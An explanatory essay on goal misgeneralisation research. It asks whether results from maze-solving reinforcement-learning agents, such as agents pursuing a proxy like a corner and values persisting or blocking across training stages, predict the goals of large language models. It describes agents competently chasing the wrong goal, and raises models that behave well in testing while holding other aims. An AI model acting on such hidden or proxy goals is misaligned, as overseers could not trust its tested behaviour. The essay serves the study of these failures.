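# Do findings about how small reinforcement-learning agents acquire goals hold for large language models?

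## Small agents, language models and what would have to carry over

Goal generalisation is the question of what an AI system will pursue in situations unlike those it was trained in. Much of the controlled research on it uses small agents that move through simple video-game worlds, because an experimenter can train hundreds of them in slightly different ways and compare the results. Large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots and coding agents, matter most in practice, but a single training run can occupy a thousand processors for weeks. Some researchers now propose to predict the goals of language models with methods they developed on small agents. Whether they can depends on how similar the two kinds of system are and on what exactly is expected to carry over.

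### The mouse and the cheese

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy, π(a | o), gives the probability of taking action a after observation o. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

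In the maze studies, the policy is a convolutional network. It takes a picture of the maze as a grid of pixel values and slides small filters across it, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of red. Later layers combine these responses, and the last one scores each possible move. Because each filter passes over the whole picture, the network can detect an object wherever it lies. The numbers in the filters and connections are the network's parameters, or weights. A small maze agent has a few million, all random at the start of training.

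Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they later placed it at random, the agent still navigated new mazes competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The mazes with scattered cheese are out of distribution because they differ systematically from the training mazes. In training, "reach the cheese" and "reach the upper right corner" earned the same reward, so the agent had no incentive to learn one goal over the other. The result is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or bumps into walls. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous, since an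 agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. The first is that the agent is optimising some reward function, and the second is that it is following a policy with no goal. Each explanation is averaged over the candidate reward functions or policies. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it gets low reward in the new environment and yet, on average, the first explanation gives its paths a higher probability than the second. "Goal" here describes behaviour, meaning what a model reliably chooses or moves towards when it has alternatives, and implies nothing about inner experience or intention.

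Goals of this kind also come in degrees. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese vary within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network trained with cheese in the top right five-by-five squares. It went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Describing the network as having one goal or the other would miss this variation, which is one reason later work gives each option a preference score.

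### The stages of a language model's training

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this through a training pipeline, a sequence of stages with different data and objectives.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Training on an enormous body of text maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability the model gives to each token that actually came next. The resulting base model is fluent and has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same kind of objective on a much smaller collection of prompts with good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to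 the rejected one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) classes DPO as an alternative to reinforcement learning because it uses the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes answers that are scored either by a second network that imitates human judgements or by a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the fixed-rule version, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Another, PPO, is also used to train the maze agents, so language models and small agents need not differ in their update rule.

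The proportions of training in each stage are easiest to see in a model whose makers published everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage with long documents, followed by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything up to the end of the long-document stage took about 47 days, most of it on 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. The stages also overlap more than their names suggest, since the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages.

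The order of training stages also varies. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, put reinforcement learning before DPO and ended the training of their smaller model with a stage that aligns it to a published charter of values. The Olmo team also made a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Anyone predicting goals from training history therefore has to account for several different histories, even among language models with open recipes.

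### Starting from something

The two kinds of training differ most in their starting point. The maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) begin with random weights, so the first stage has to create both the ability to navigate and whatever the agent ends up pursuing. This works because the maze is only eight squares by eight and each episode allows 200 moves, so an agent moving at random reaches the object often enough to give training something to reinforce.

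A language model could not find a mathematical proof by blind wandering among tokens. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, spell out the correspondence with the classical setting. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the next token, and the environment does nothing except append it. With verifiable rewards the score usually arrives only at the end, for the answer as a whole. The objective is also different. Training maximises the expected value of

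r(x, y)/c − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, c is a constant, and the second term measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty keeps the language fluent and discourages tricks that please the scorer. It also ties the outcome to what the model was like beforehand.

Clay and colleagues tested how much reinforcement learning depends on what a model already does by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which had about a 3.5% chance of producing it before training, learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned, and neither did a model in which they had first suppressed the quotation to almost zero. This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards, but with partial credit for coming close, reinforcement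 learning could instil behaviour that the starting model practically never showed.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a language model or only brings out those it has, and argues that the answer depends on the model's state before that training. In Qu's experiments with three small language models and artificial tasks, a model could perform every component step reliably and still fail to learn the combination if none of its samples was a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to improve the model from there.

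All of this evidence is about abilities, so extending it to goals is an inference. It is a natural one, because a language model starts reinforcement learning with many tendencies absorbed from text in which people want, recommend and refuse things, and reward can select among them. If that is right, the closest maze counterpart to language-model post-training is an agent's second stage, when it already values something and is now rewarded for reaching a different object. The match is still loose, because the maze agent's first stage is reinforcement learning towards a single object, whereas pretraining is imitation of text by countless authors, with no reward. *Controllable AI* (2026) also separates reinforcement learning from pretraining and SFT, on the grounds that only reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy and optimises it over its own outputs. DPO blurs this distinction,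 since Xu and colleagues drew some of their answer pairs from the model in training. Brown and Young define a pipeline as a sequence of goal-directed reinforcement-learning stages, which excludes most of a language model's training.

### Two programmes with nearly the same name

The idea that a network's history explains it better than a snapshot does predates the maze experiments. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra argues for it by analogy with evolutionary biology. Some structures in a finished network may be vestiges of early training that are no longer useful, and small accidents early on can push a model in a direction from which it does not recover. Saphra also says this history is hard to study in practice, because companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models and outsiders almost never see more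 than one training run of a large model.

This kind of study became known as "developmental interpretability". Kendiukhov (2025) uses the term broadly in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, for any work on how a language model's internal mechanisms form and change during training. More narrowly, it refers to the research programme set out in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), which starts from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics due to Sumio Watanabe. A model's loss, which measures its error, can be pictured as a landscape over all possible settings of the model's weights. The theory relates the shape of this landscape where the loss is low to what the model learns. It also predicts sudden shifts, or phase transitions, from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate.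 Hoogland and colleagues hoped to understand a finished network as the sum of such transitions.

They acknowledged that this could fail in several ways. Only a small share of the important structure might form in transitions, or transitions might be too frequent to sort. Each might involve most of the network, or they might not combine into anything meaningful. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the agenda later, noted that the theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out at this scale, and that its relation to the gradient descent that actually trains networks still had to be worked out. The programme has grown nonetheless. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's complexity that researchers estimate from the loss landscape around its weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott,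 Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies it to much larger language models.

In May 2026, Jason Brown, Edward Young and colleagues proposed a different project, developmental cognitive interpretability. It studies goals, preferences and motivations as variables in a model of behaviour, at a level between what the system does and its weights. It addresses the problem that a model may behave well in tests because it has the intended aims, or because it has other aims that happen to call for the same conduct during testing. Developers cannot always distinguish these cases by examining the model at one point in time. Knowing how the model developed might help them do so, and might even let them forecast the effect of a pipeline before they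 run it.

The two programmes therefore need different information, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Work on loss geometry requires the model's weights, preferably from many points during training. Its results describe complexity and timing, which do not by themselves show what the model prefers. The cognitive programme requires a description of the training and a record of choices by comparable models.

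### What the second programme assumes

Its authors rest it on four assumptions, each more specific than the one before:

- **A1.** What an AI does out of distribution is not arbitrary. It has structure, though people may not be able to read that structure easily.
- **A2.** A few interpretable variables capture the structure. For a maze agent these might be how much it values red things and how much it values crosses.
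- **A3.** Training information alone predicts how those variables change. This covers everything that goes into training, including the architecture and the optimiser, and excludes any test or inspection of the finished model.
- **A4.** Researchers can learn the links from training to variables, and from variables to behaviour, by observing similar AIs, and what they learn then holds for pipelines and situations they have not yet seen.

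A1 and A2 could both be true while A3 is false. In that case, a model's preferences could be described compactly, but only after someone had trained and questioned the model. The description would be useful, but not for forecasting. A4 matters most for safety, because a dangerous model would do harm in situations that nobody can stage beforehand.

Brown, Young and colleagues have initial evidence for the method from one toy setting, the 2026 maze experiment, and they say their main current uncertainty is whether it extends to language models. For A1 and A2, they cite existing findings on language models. They acknowledge that no one has directly shown A3 or A4, and offer indirect support, such as the regular way a model's prediction error falls with more data and computing power.

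### Three things "transfer" could mean

Suppose someone trains a language model in two stages and finds that a preference from the first survives the second, as happens with small agents in mazes. The phenomenon would then have carried over qualitatively. Researchers would know what to look for and which pipelines to distrust, but not how large the effect would be in a given case.

A stronger result would be that the same form of equation fits language models. Brown and Young describe a maze agent's choices by giving each object a score and setting the probability of choosing A over B to σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the scores are equal, the agent chooses A 50% of the time; if A leads by one point, 73%; and if it leads by two, 88%. Their method of latent policy gradients adds a rule for how training changes the scores, by simulating the change in a few hidden variables.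 Either the equation or the training rule could hold for a language model with entirely different scores. Similarly, under Hooke's law the pull of any spring is proportional to its stretch, but the stiffness of each spring has to be measured. A good fit alone would be weak evidence because, as Brown and Young note, a large enough set of hidden variables can trivially reproduce any behaviour. The equation therefore has to predict the choices of models that weren't used to fit it.

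Finally, we shouldn't expect the numbers fitted in mazes to apply to a language model. They measure how quickly a convolutional network comes to value crosses, rings, red or black in a picture, and a model that works on text has no corresponding quantities. Brown and Young attribute the greater pull of shape over colour in their agents to the built-in biases of convolutional networks, but they regard the framework as independent of architecture.

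The results differ even between maze experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. Both teams used convolutional networks, PPO and mazes, but they differed in network depth and in how the objects looked on the screen. Such small details were apparently enough to reverse the preference.

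In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) separate universal phenomena, simple empirical laws and the parameters of a particular system in much the same way, and find examples of the first two across many kinds of network. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. A maze with twelve possible goal objects is such a case, so agreement between mazes and language models, even on the form of the equation, has to be shown rather than assumed.

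Assumption A4 needs some numbers to carry over, but only between similar systems, from language models whose pipelines researchers have already studied to the next one. To get those numbers, researchers would have to refit the equation on language models, using features that matter in text instead of colours and shapes.

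## How goals form and persist in a maze-solving agent

The evidence that small agents acquire goals in a regular way comes from a handful of maze studies published between 2021 and 2026. The earlier studies examined a single agent closely or retrained the same agent many times. Brown and Young then varied the training history across hundreds of agents, and their findings are the ones that might carry over to language models.

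### Corners, keys and a wall

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in several agents, including the mouse that ignored the cheese and ran to the corner. Another agent earned a reward for each chest it opened in a maze, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

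Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy, meaning another goal that coincides with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. These conditions don't guarantee it. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn, either because its features are simpler or because the agent comes across it more often, as with keys. Later work supports their view that agents remain competent when they fail in this way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents in similar corner and key mazes that did badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy, even though nobody had used the proxy score to train them.

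Separating the proxy from the goal during training helps, though how much depends on the game. In CoinRun, a platform game with the coin at the right-hand end of each level, the agent learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The maze agent's habit of going to the corner was harder to break, and persisted even when the cheese's position varied considerably during training.

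CoinRun also showed that two parts of one agent can learn different goals. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. Yet when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials. A goal inferred from behaviour is therefore the actor's and need not match what the critic has learned.

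Mini and colleagues tested whether their network switched between cheese and corner at random. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese forked off from the route to the corner. A simple statistical model predicted the network's choice from three distances: the straight line from the corner to the cheese, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the path from the fork to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after they allowed for the length of the path. That is odd for an efficient planner, because only the path affects how soon the reward arrives. They concluded that the sight of cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it.

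Mini and colleagues also found eleven channels, out of 128 in a middle layer, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single value out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to a chosen part of the maze. But moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all eleven channels, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they had not found. This redundancy is one reason to suspect that later training might leave an old goal partly intact, though they did not test this with further training.

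### The same training, different goals

Neither study trained enough copies of an agent to show how much its goal depends on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains in. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents, in large groups whose members differed only in the seed. They started from a test by Langosco and colleagues, who had given an agent trained on yellow lines a choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

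That experiment was flawed. The software shrank each picture before passing it to the network, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The yellow line and the yellow gem were also slightly different shades. Because the agent often couldn't see the line, its preference for the gem is weak evidence that it valued colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test with visible objects, pure colours and small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line. Most of them still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. But many agents chose a green line over the yellow gem. These agents now seemed to prefer shape, although their training had not changed.

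The proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. The network receives separate grids for red, green and blue, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it through either. To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line still looks like the line it trained on, but to one that relies on the red grid, a green line is hard to detect and the yellow gem stands out. The apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of grid, though not entirely, because an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

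Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the object appeared only in the red channel of the agents' input. They expected no misgeneralisation, but when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half the agents pursued the line, which matched the trained shape, and half pursued the gem, which matched the colour. This split remained unexplained. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their simplified mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything as general as a shape.

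### Hundreds of training histories

Brown and Young asked how an agent's goal depends on what it trains on and in what order. In their eight-by-eight mazes, each square is a wall with a probability of 0.2, and the program discards any maze with unreachable squares. The agent and the goal object start in random open squares, so no fixed location can serve as a proxy. The agent sees the maze as a 128-by-128-pixel image. Its network has 4.8 million weights, nearly all in one layer that connects the output of three convolutional layers to 512 units. The agent trains with PPO for 3 million steps per stage.

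The twelve training objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The tests add a fourth colour (green) and two more shapes (circle and hollow diamond), for a total of 24 objects. A one-stage agent trains on a single goal object. A two-stage agent does the same, then continues training from those weights with a new goal. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained only in mazes that held just the goal object. The other 190 encountered distractors, which are objects that earn no reward, at some stage of training.

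After training, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached, if either. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for a total of more than eight million episodes across all agents.

### Whether the choices are consistent

These choices reveal goals only if they are consistent with one another. To check this, Brown and Young converted the preference scores to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Elo scores follow the same logistic curve σ on a different scale, where the agent chooses an object ten times as often as one that scores 400 points lower. Brown and Young treated "reached neither object" as another competitor and fixed its score at zero, so the agent is more likely to reach neither object than to reach one with a negative score. According to *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, the scores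 compress 276 choice probabilities into 24 numbers.

For each agent, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, repeating this until every pair had been held out once. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties (pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points).

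The test could have failed in two ways. The agent might have chosen red crosses over blue rings, blue rings over black diamonds, and black diamonds over red crosses, a cycle that no three scores can represent. Or how strongly a red cross attracted the agent might have depended on which other object was in the maze. In either case, scores fitted to some pairs would have predicted the others badly, and there would have been no general answer to how much the agent values red crosses. Brown and Young state all their later findings in terms of these scores, so those findings would have lost their meaning too.

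Passing the test shows only that the agent has a fairly stable ranking of objects. Each object appears in 23 pairs, and about 17 of those are used to fit the scores, so the test doesn't cover any object that was left out of the fit. The scores also average over many maze layouts, so a network like the one Mini and colleagues studied could pass. An agent that goes to whichever of two objects looks closer, with some bias towards red, still has a stable average preference for red.

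There is a little independent evidence that the agents' preferences are consistent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched their 512 white-line agents for unusual behaviour and listed one with circular preferences: cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, and purple over cyan. Its choices were so close to even that they attributed the circular pattern to chance.

### What an agent learns from one object

If the goal is always a red cross, redness and cross shape predict the reward equally well, so the agent could come to pursue either. Brown and Young's red-cross agent strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while their red-diamond agent strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. They call this difference in how strongly features attract agents "feature salience". They measured a feature's salience by averaging each agent's scores over all objects with that feature, then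 averaging the results over all one-stage agents whose goal had it.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, and agents trained on black objects generalised by shape instead. This makes sense because the walls are also black, so the colour does little to distinguish the goal. The red-diamond agent shows that the preference for shape over colour is only a tendency. Salience depends on the particular features as they appear on the screen, so red can outweigh a diamond shape even though it would not outweigh a cross.

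Training agents on one feature also raised or lowered how much they valued features that their goal did not have, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. They fitted a predictive method, latent policy gradients, to these data. Its strongest positive link is between diamonds and circles, and its strongest negative link is between crosses and rings. The positive link is easy to understand because diamonds and circles look much alike when drawn in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but the negative link is harder to explain.

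Agents ignored most objects and scored below zero on average. Those trained on more distinct features pursued more kinds of object. A second stage of training therefore does more than replace one target with another.

### What a second stage adds and leaves behind

One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. By the end it valued crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, an effect called value persistence. An agent trained only on red crosses did not have these preferences.

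To check that the case was typical, Brown and Young tested every feature that appeared only in the first of two goals. For each feature, they compared agents whose first goal included it with agents whose pipelines were identical except for a different feature in its place. Including the feature in the first goal raised the final score by a large margin, whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

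Nothing in the second stage discouraged the old preference. The mazes held only red crosses, so an agent that would also have walked to a blue diamond lost no reward. The comparison leaves out pipelines with distractors, where the old object might be present but earn no reward. It therefore shows that a value survives when later training doesn't involve it, which is a weaker result than surviving training against it. The weaker result could still matter for language models, because their later training cannot cover every preference they absorbed earlier.

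If the two goals share a feature, this changes what the agent learns in the second stage. Another agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses. Although crosses attract agents more strongly than any other feature, this agent valued them far less than the agent trained only on red crosses did, and its preference for red had grown.

Value strengthening and value inhibition both occur across the two-stage pipelines without distractors. The shared feature ends up scoring much higher than it would if it appeared only in the second goal, and the new feature ends up scoring much lower than it would if the two goals had nothing in common.

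Order should therefore matter when goals share a feature. An agent that meets the red cross first can learn to value crosses before it has learned to value red, whereas an agent that starts with the red diamond mostly cannot. Brown and Young found this by comparing training pipelines with the same pipelines in reverse order. When the goals shared a feature, crosses often scored much lower if they came second, but otherwise reversing the order made no strong difference. Even with this effect, order accounted for a fairly small part of the overall variation in preferences, and which objects an agent had trained on mattered more.

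### Why an old value might block a new one

The agents' learning curves may help explain inhibition. When the goal changes, the average reward usually drops and then recovers quickly. In some pipelines it doesn't drop at all, because the new object has a feature that the agent already pursues. For example, an agent trained to pursue red objects walks up to its first red cross and collects the reward. PPO strengthens actions that turn out better than the critic predicted, which rarely happens when the agent succeeds in nearly every episode. Training then puts little pressure on the agent to learn anything about crosses.

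Animal psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food no longer surprises it. Brown and Young note the resemblance and also relate their findings to gradient starvation in neural networks.

The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses a network learning to tell two classes apart. Every example of one class contains a common feature, and a few also contain a rarer feature that never occurs in the other class and so is enough to identify the class by itself. Yet when only a tenth of the examples had the rarer feature, the network gave the right class a probability of at most 72% when shown that feature alone. The network could already classify the training examples easily using the common feature, so there was little error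 left from which to learn the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. With a label y of +1 or −1 and a network output ŷ, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yŷ)). The training signal from that example is proportional to the slope of the loss, whose size is 1/(1 + e^(yŷ)). This is 0.5 when the network is undecided (yŷ = 0) and about 0.007 once one feature has pushed yŷ up to 5. The training signal is then roughly 75 times weaker than at the start for every feature in the example, including those the network has not yet learned.

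Their formal definition concerns the end of training. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that making i stronger leaves the network responding less to j. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens when two features have different strengths and the training examples couple them. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network whose output is approximately linear in its weights. In a demonstration with an ordinary small network, they arranged two groups of points so that the horizontal coordinate alone could just separate them. The network then ignored the vertical coordinate, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser changed that.

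The maze result fits this mechanism well, but only by analogy. The theorem covers learning from labelled examples, not rewards. In the theorem, one feature dominates because it is stronger in the data, whereas in the two-stage maze pipeline, red dominates because the agent learned it earlier. In both cases, once the learner succeeds by using one feature, little training signal remains for learning another.

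Brown and Young also mention loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to become worse at learning as training goes on. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that become unable to fit new data from those that fit it but generalise poorly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes loss of plasticity to several mechanisms, namely units that stop responding, weights that keep growing, and internal features that collapse into fewer dimensions. However, *AltNet* (2025) calls the underlying cause unknown, and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes many measures that correlate with loss of plasticity but no clearly identified causal mechanism.

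A general loss of plasticity is a poor explanation for inhibition, because such a loss should weaken whatever the agent learns second. The agent that switched from blue diamonds to red crosses had just as much earlier training as the one that switched from red diamonds to red crosses, and it did come to value crosses. Reward also recovered quickly after most goal changes, which suggests that the networks could still learn.

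The agents may also not have trained long enough to lose plasticity. Under Brown and Young's settings, 3 million steps correspond to about 470,000 weight updates per stage. The economics survey reports a finding that standard networks lose all plasticity within a few million updates. This comparison is rough, and short training doesn't guarantee that plasticity is preserved. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found the loss most pronounced early in training, though they used simulated control tasks and a different algorithm.

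Primacy bias, a related effect, cannot explain why blue stayed attractive. In one experiment that the survey describes, 100 steps of excessive updating at the start harmed an agent for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards. The survey traces primacy bias to a store of past experience from which the algorithm keeps resampling early events, but PPO discards its data after each round of updates. The attraction to blue may have persisted simply because nothing in the second stage rewarded unlearning it.

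### Which findings are secure

The stronger influence of shape agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks, which tend to classify images by shape rather than colour. But the colour-versus-shape study weakens this finding more than any other. With twelve training objects and one seed per pipeline, there are only twelve one-stage agents without distractors, so the salience of crosses is an average over three agents and that of red an average over four. That is a very small sample, given that when Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained one red-line agent 100 times, the results split about evenly between colour and shape. Brown and Young's red and blue each use a single colour grid, which avoids the ambiguity of yellow, but the red line also used a single grid and its results still varied. The estimates of feature confusion are no more reliable, because they come from the same twelve agents.

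The same study strengthens the broader point about salience by showing that how objects and backgrounds appear in the input can determine which feature an agent pursues. Brown and Young's finding about black, the colour of the walls, is another example.

The findings on persistence, strengthening and inhibition are better supported because they come from comparisons between groups of two-stage agents, of which there were 96 without distractors. Variation between random seeds adds noise to both sides of each comparison, but there is no reason for it to favour one side. Brown and Young argue that training on so many permutations of the objects serves a similar purpose to repeating seeds. This is true for the averages but not for individual agents. If someone retrained the agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses, the new copy might well value crosses. Rare outliers are also likely to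 be missed, since a set of 298 agents will more often than not contain no case of a behaviour that occurs once in 500 runs.

Every agent used the same small convolutional network, PPO and the same kind of maze, so repeating the training would not show whether the findings hold outside this setting. Brown and Young name action-value methods as a priority for further tests. These methods estimate each action's worth and choose by that estimate, instead of adjusting the policy directly, and they might respond differently to a goal that the agent can already reach. The experiment also had at most two stages, so it can't show whether a value from the first stage would last through a fifth.

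Training length might also matter. Brown and Young point to evidence that networks sometimes replace an easy shortcut with a more general solution if training continues long after they have mastered the task. If that happened in the mazes, both salience and early values could have less effect on agents trained for much more than 3 million steps per stage.

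## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences using only a description of its training, such as "red diamonds, then red crosses". Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how reinforcement learning would change those numbers. The same few equations produce persistence, strengthening and inhibition, so the method may also explain why these effects occur.

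### Ten numbers in place of a network

The method describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 everywhere else. Another list of ten numbers, w, represents the agent. These are the latent variables, and training changes them. A ten-by-ten matrix S, the same for every agent, converts them into a value for each feature. The value of an object is

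v = φ · Sw,

which for a red cross is the value of red plus the value of cross.

Reaching no object has a value of zero, so an agent in a maze with one object of value v reaches it with probability p = σ(v), where σ is the logistic curve used for the preference scores. If the maze holds objects a and b, the agent reaches a with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). One unit of value equals about 174 Elo points.

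Training should make the agent more likely to reach the goal object. But if the simulation simply maximised p, v would keep growing, and the result would depend on when the simulation stopped. Brown and Young therefore maximise

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The function h is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. The constant τ sets how strongly the objective favours uncertainty. The entropy term stops v from growing forever and loosely represents whatever keeps real agents from pursuing an object every time.

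The calculation has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates training. It sets all ten latent variables to the same starting value, w₀, then takes 100 steps up the gradient of J for each training stage. Each stage starts from the latent variables the previous one produced. The outer loop compares the predicted choices with those of real agents and adjusts S, τ and w₀ to reduce the error.

S has only 55 free entries, because Brown and Young fix everything below its diagonal at zero. Adding τ and w₀ gives 57 parameters, which they fit to about 82,000 combinations of an agent and a pair of objects. All 298 agents share these parameters and differ only in their pipelines. Once the outer loop has finished, the method can forecast the preferences of an agent that nobody has trained.

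### What one stage of training does

The gradient of J is the product of three derivatives. Since p = σ(v), log((1 − p)/p) equals −v, which gives

dJ/dp = 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p) = 1 − τv.

The slope of the logistic curve is dp/dv = p(1 − p), and v = φ · Sw changes with w in the direction Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The gradient is therefore

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

The direction Sᵀφ depends only on the goal object, so the latent variables move in a straight line within a stage. The other factors set the size of each step. Learning is fastest when the agent is undecided, and it stops when v = 1/τ.

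This is enough to work out where a stage ends without simulating every step. Suppose the latent variables start at w and the goal object starts with value v. The final position must be w + cSᵀφ for some number c, and moving that far raises the goal's value by c‖Sᵀφ‖². Setting the new value equal to 1/τ gives

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two latent variables and an ordinary plane if there are three. Training moves w along Sᵀφ, which is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so w ends at the nearest point on it. Each stage therefore projects the latent variables onto its goal's hyperplane, making the smallest change that gives the new goal its full value. Old values persist because the projection changes w only along Sᵀφ.

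A two-stage pipeline projects w onto one hyperplane and then onto another. Reversing the order usually leads to a different point, except when the directions for the two goals are perpendicular, because training on one goal then doesn't change the value of the other. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of zero between them. Brown and Young's fitted parameters put the cosine at 0.35 for red diamonds and red crosses, and at −0.10 for blue diamonds and red crosses. This explains why order mattered in the mazes mainly when the two goals shared a feature.

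If training alternated between two goals many times, w would approach a point on both hyperplanes, and the order of the goals would stop mattering. Repeated projection is an old technique for solving linear equations, and *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) uses the same mathematics to study forgetting. Nobody has trained maze agents this way.

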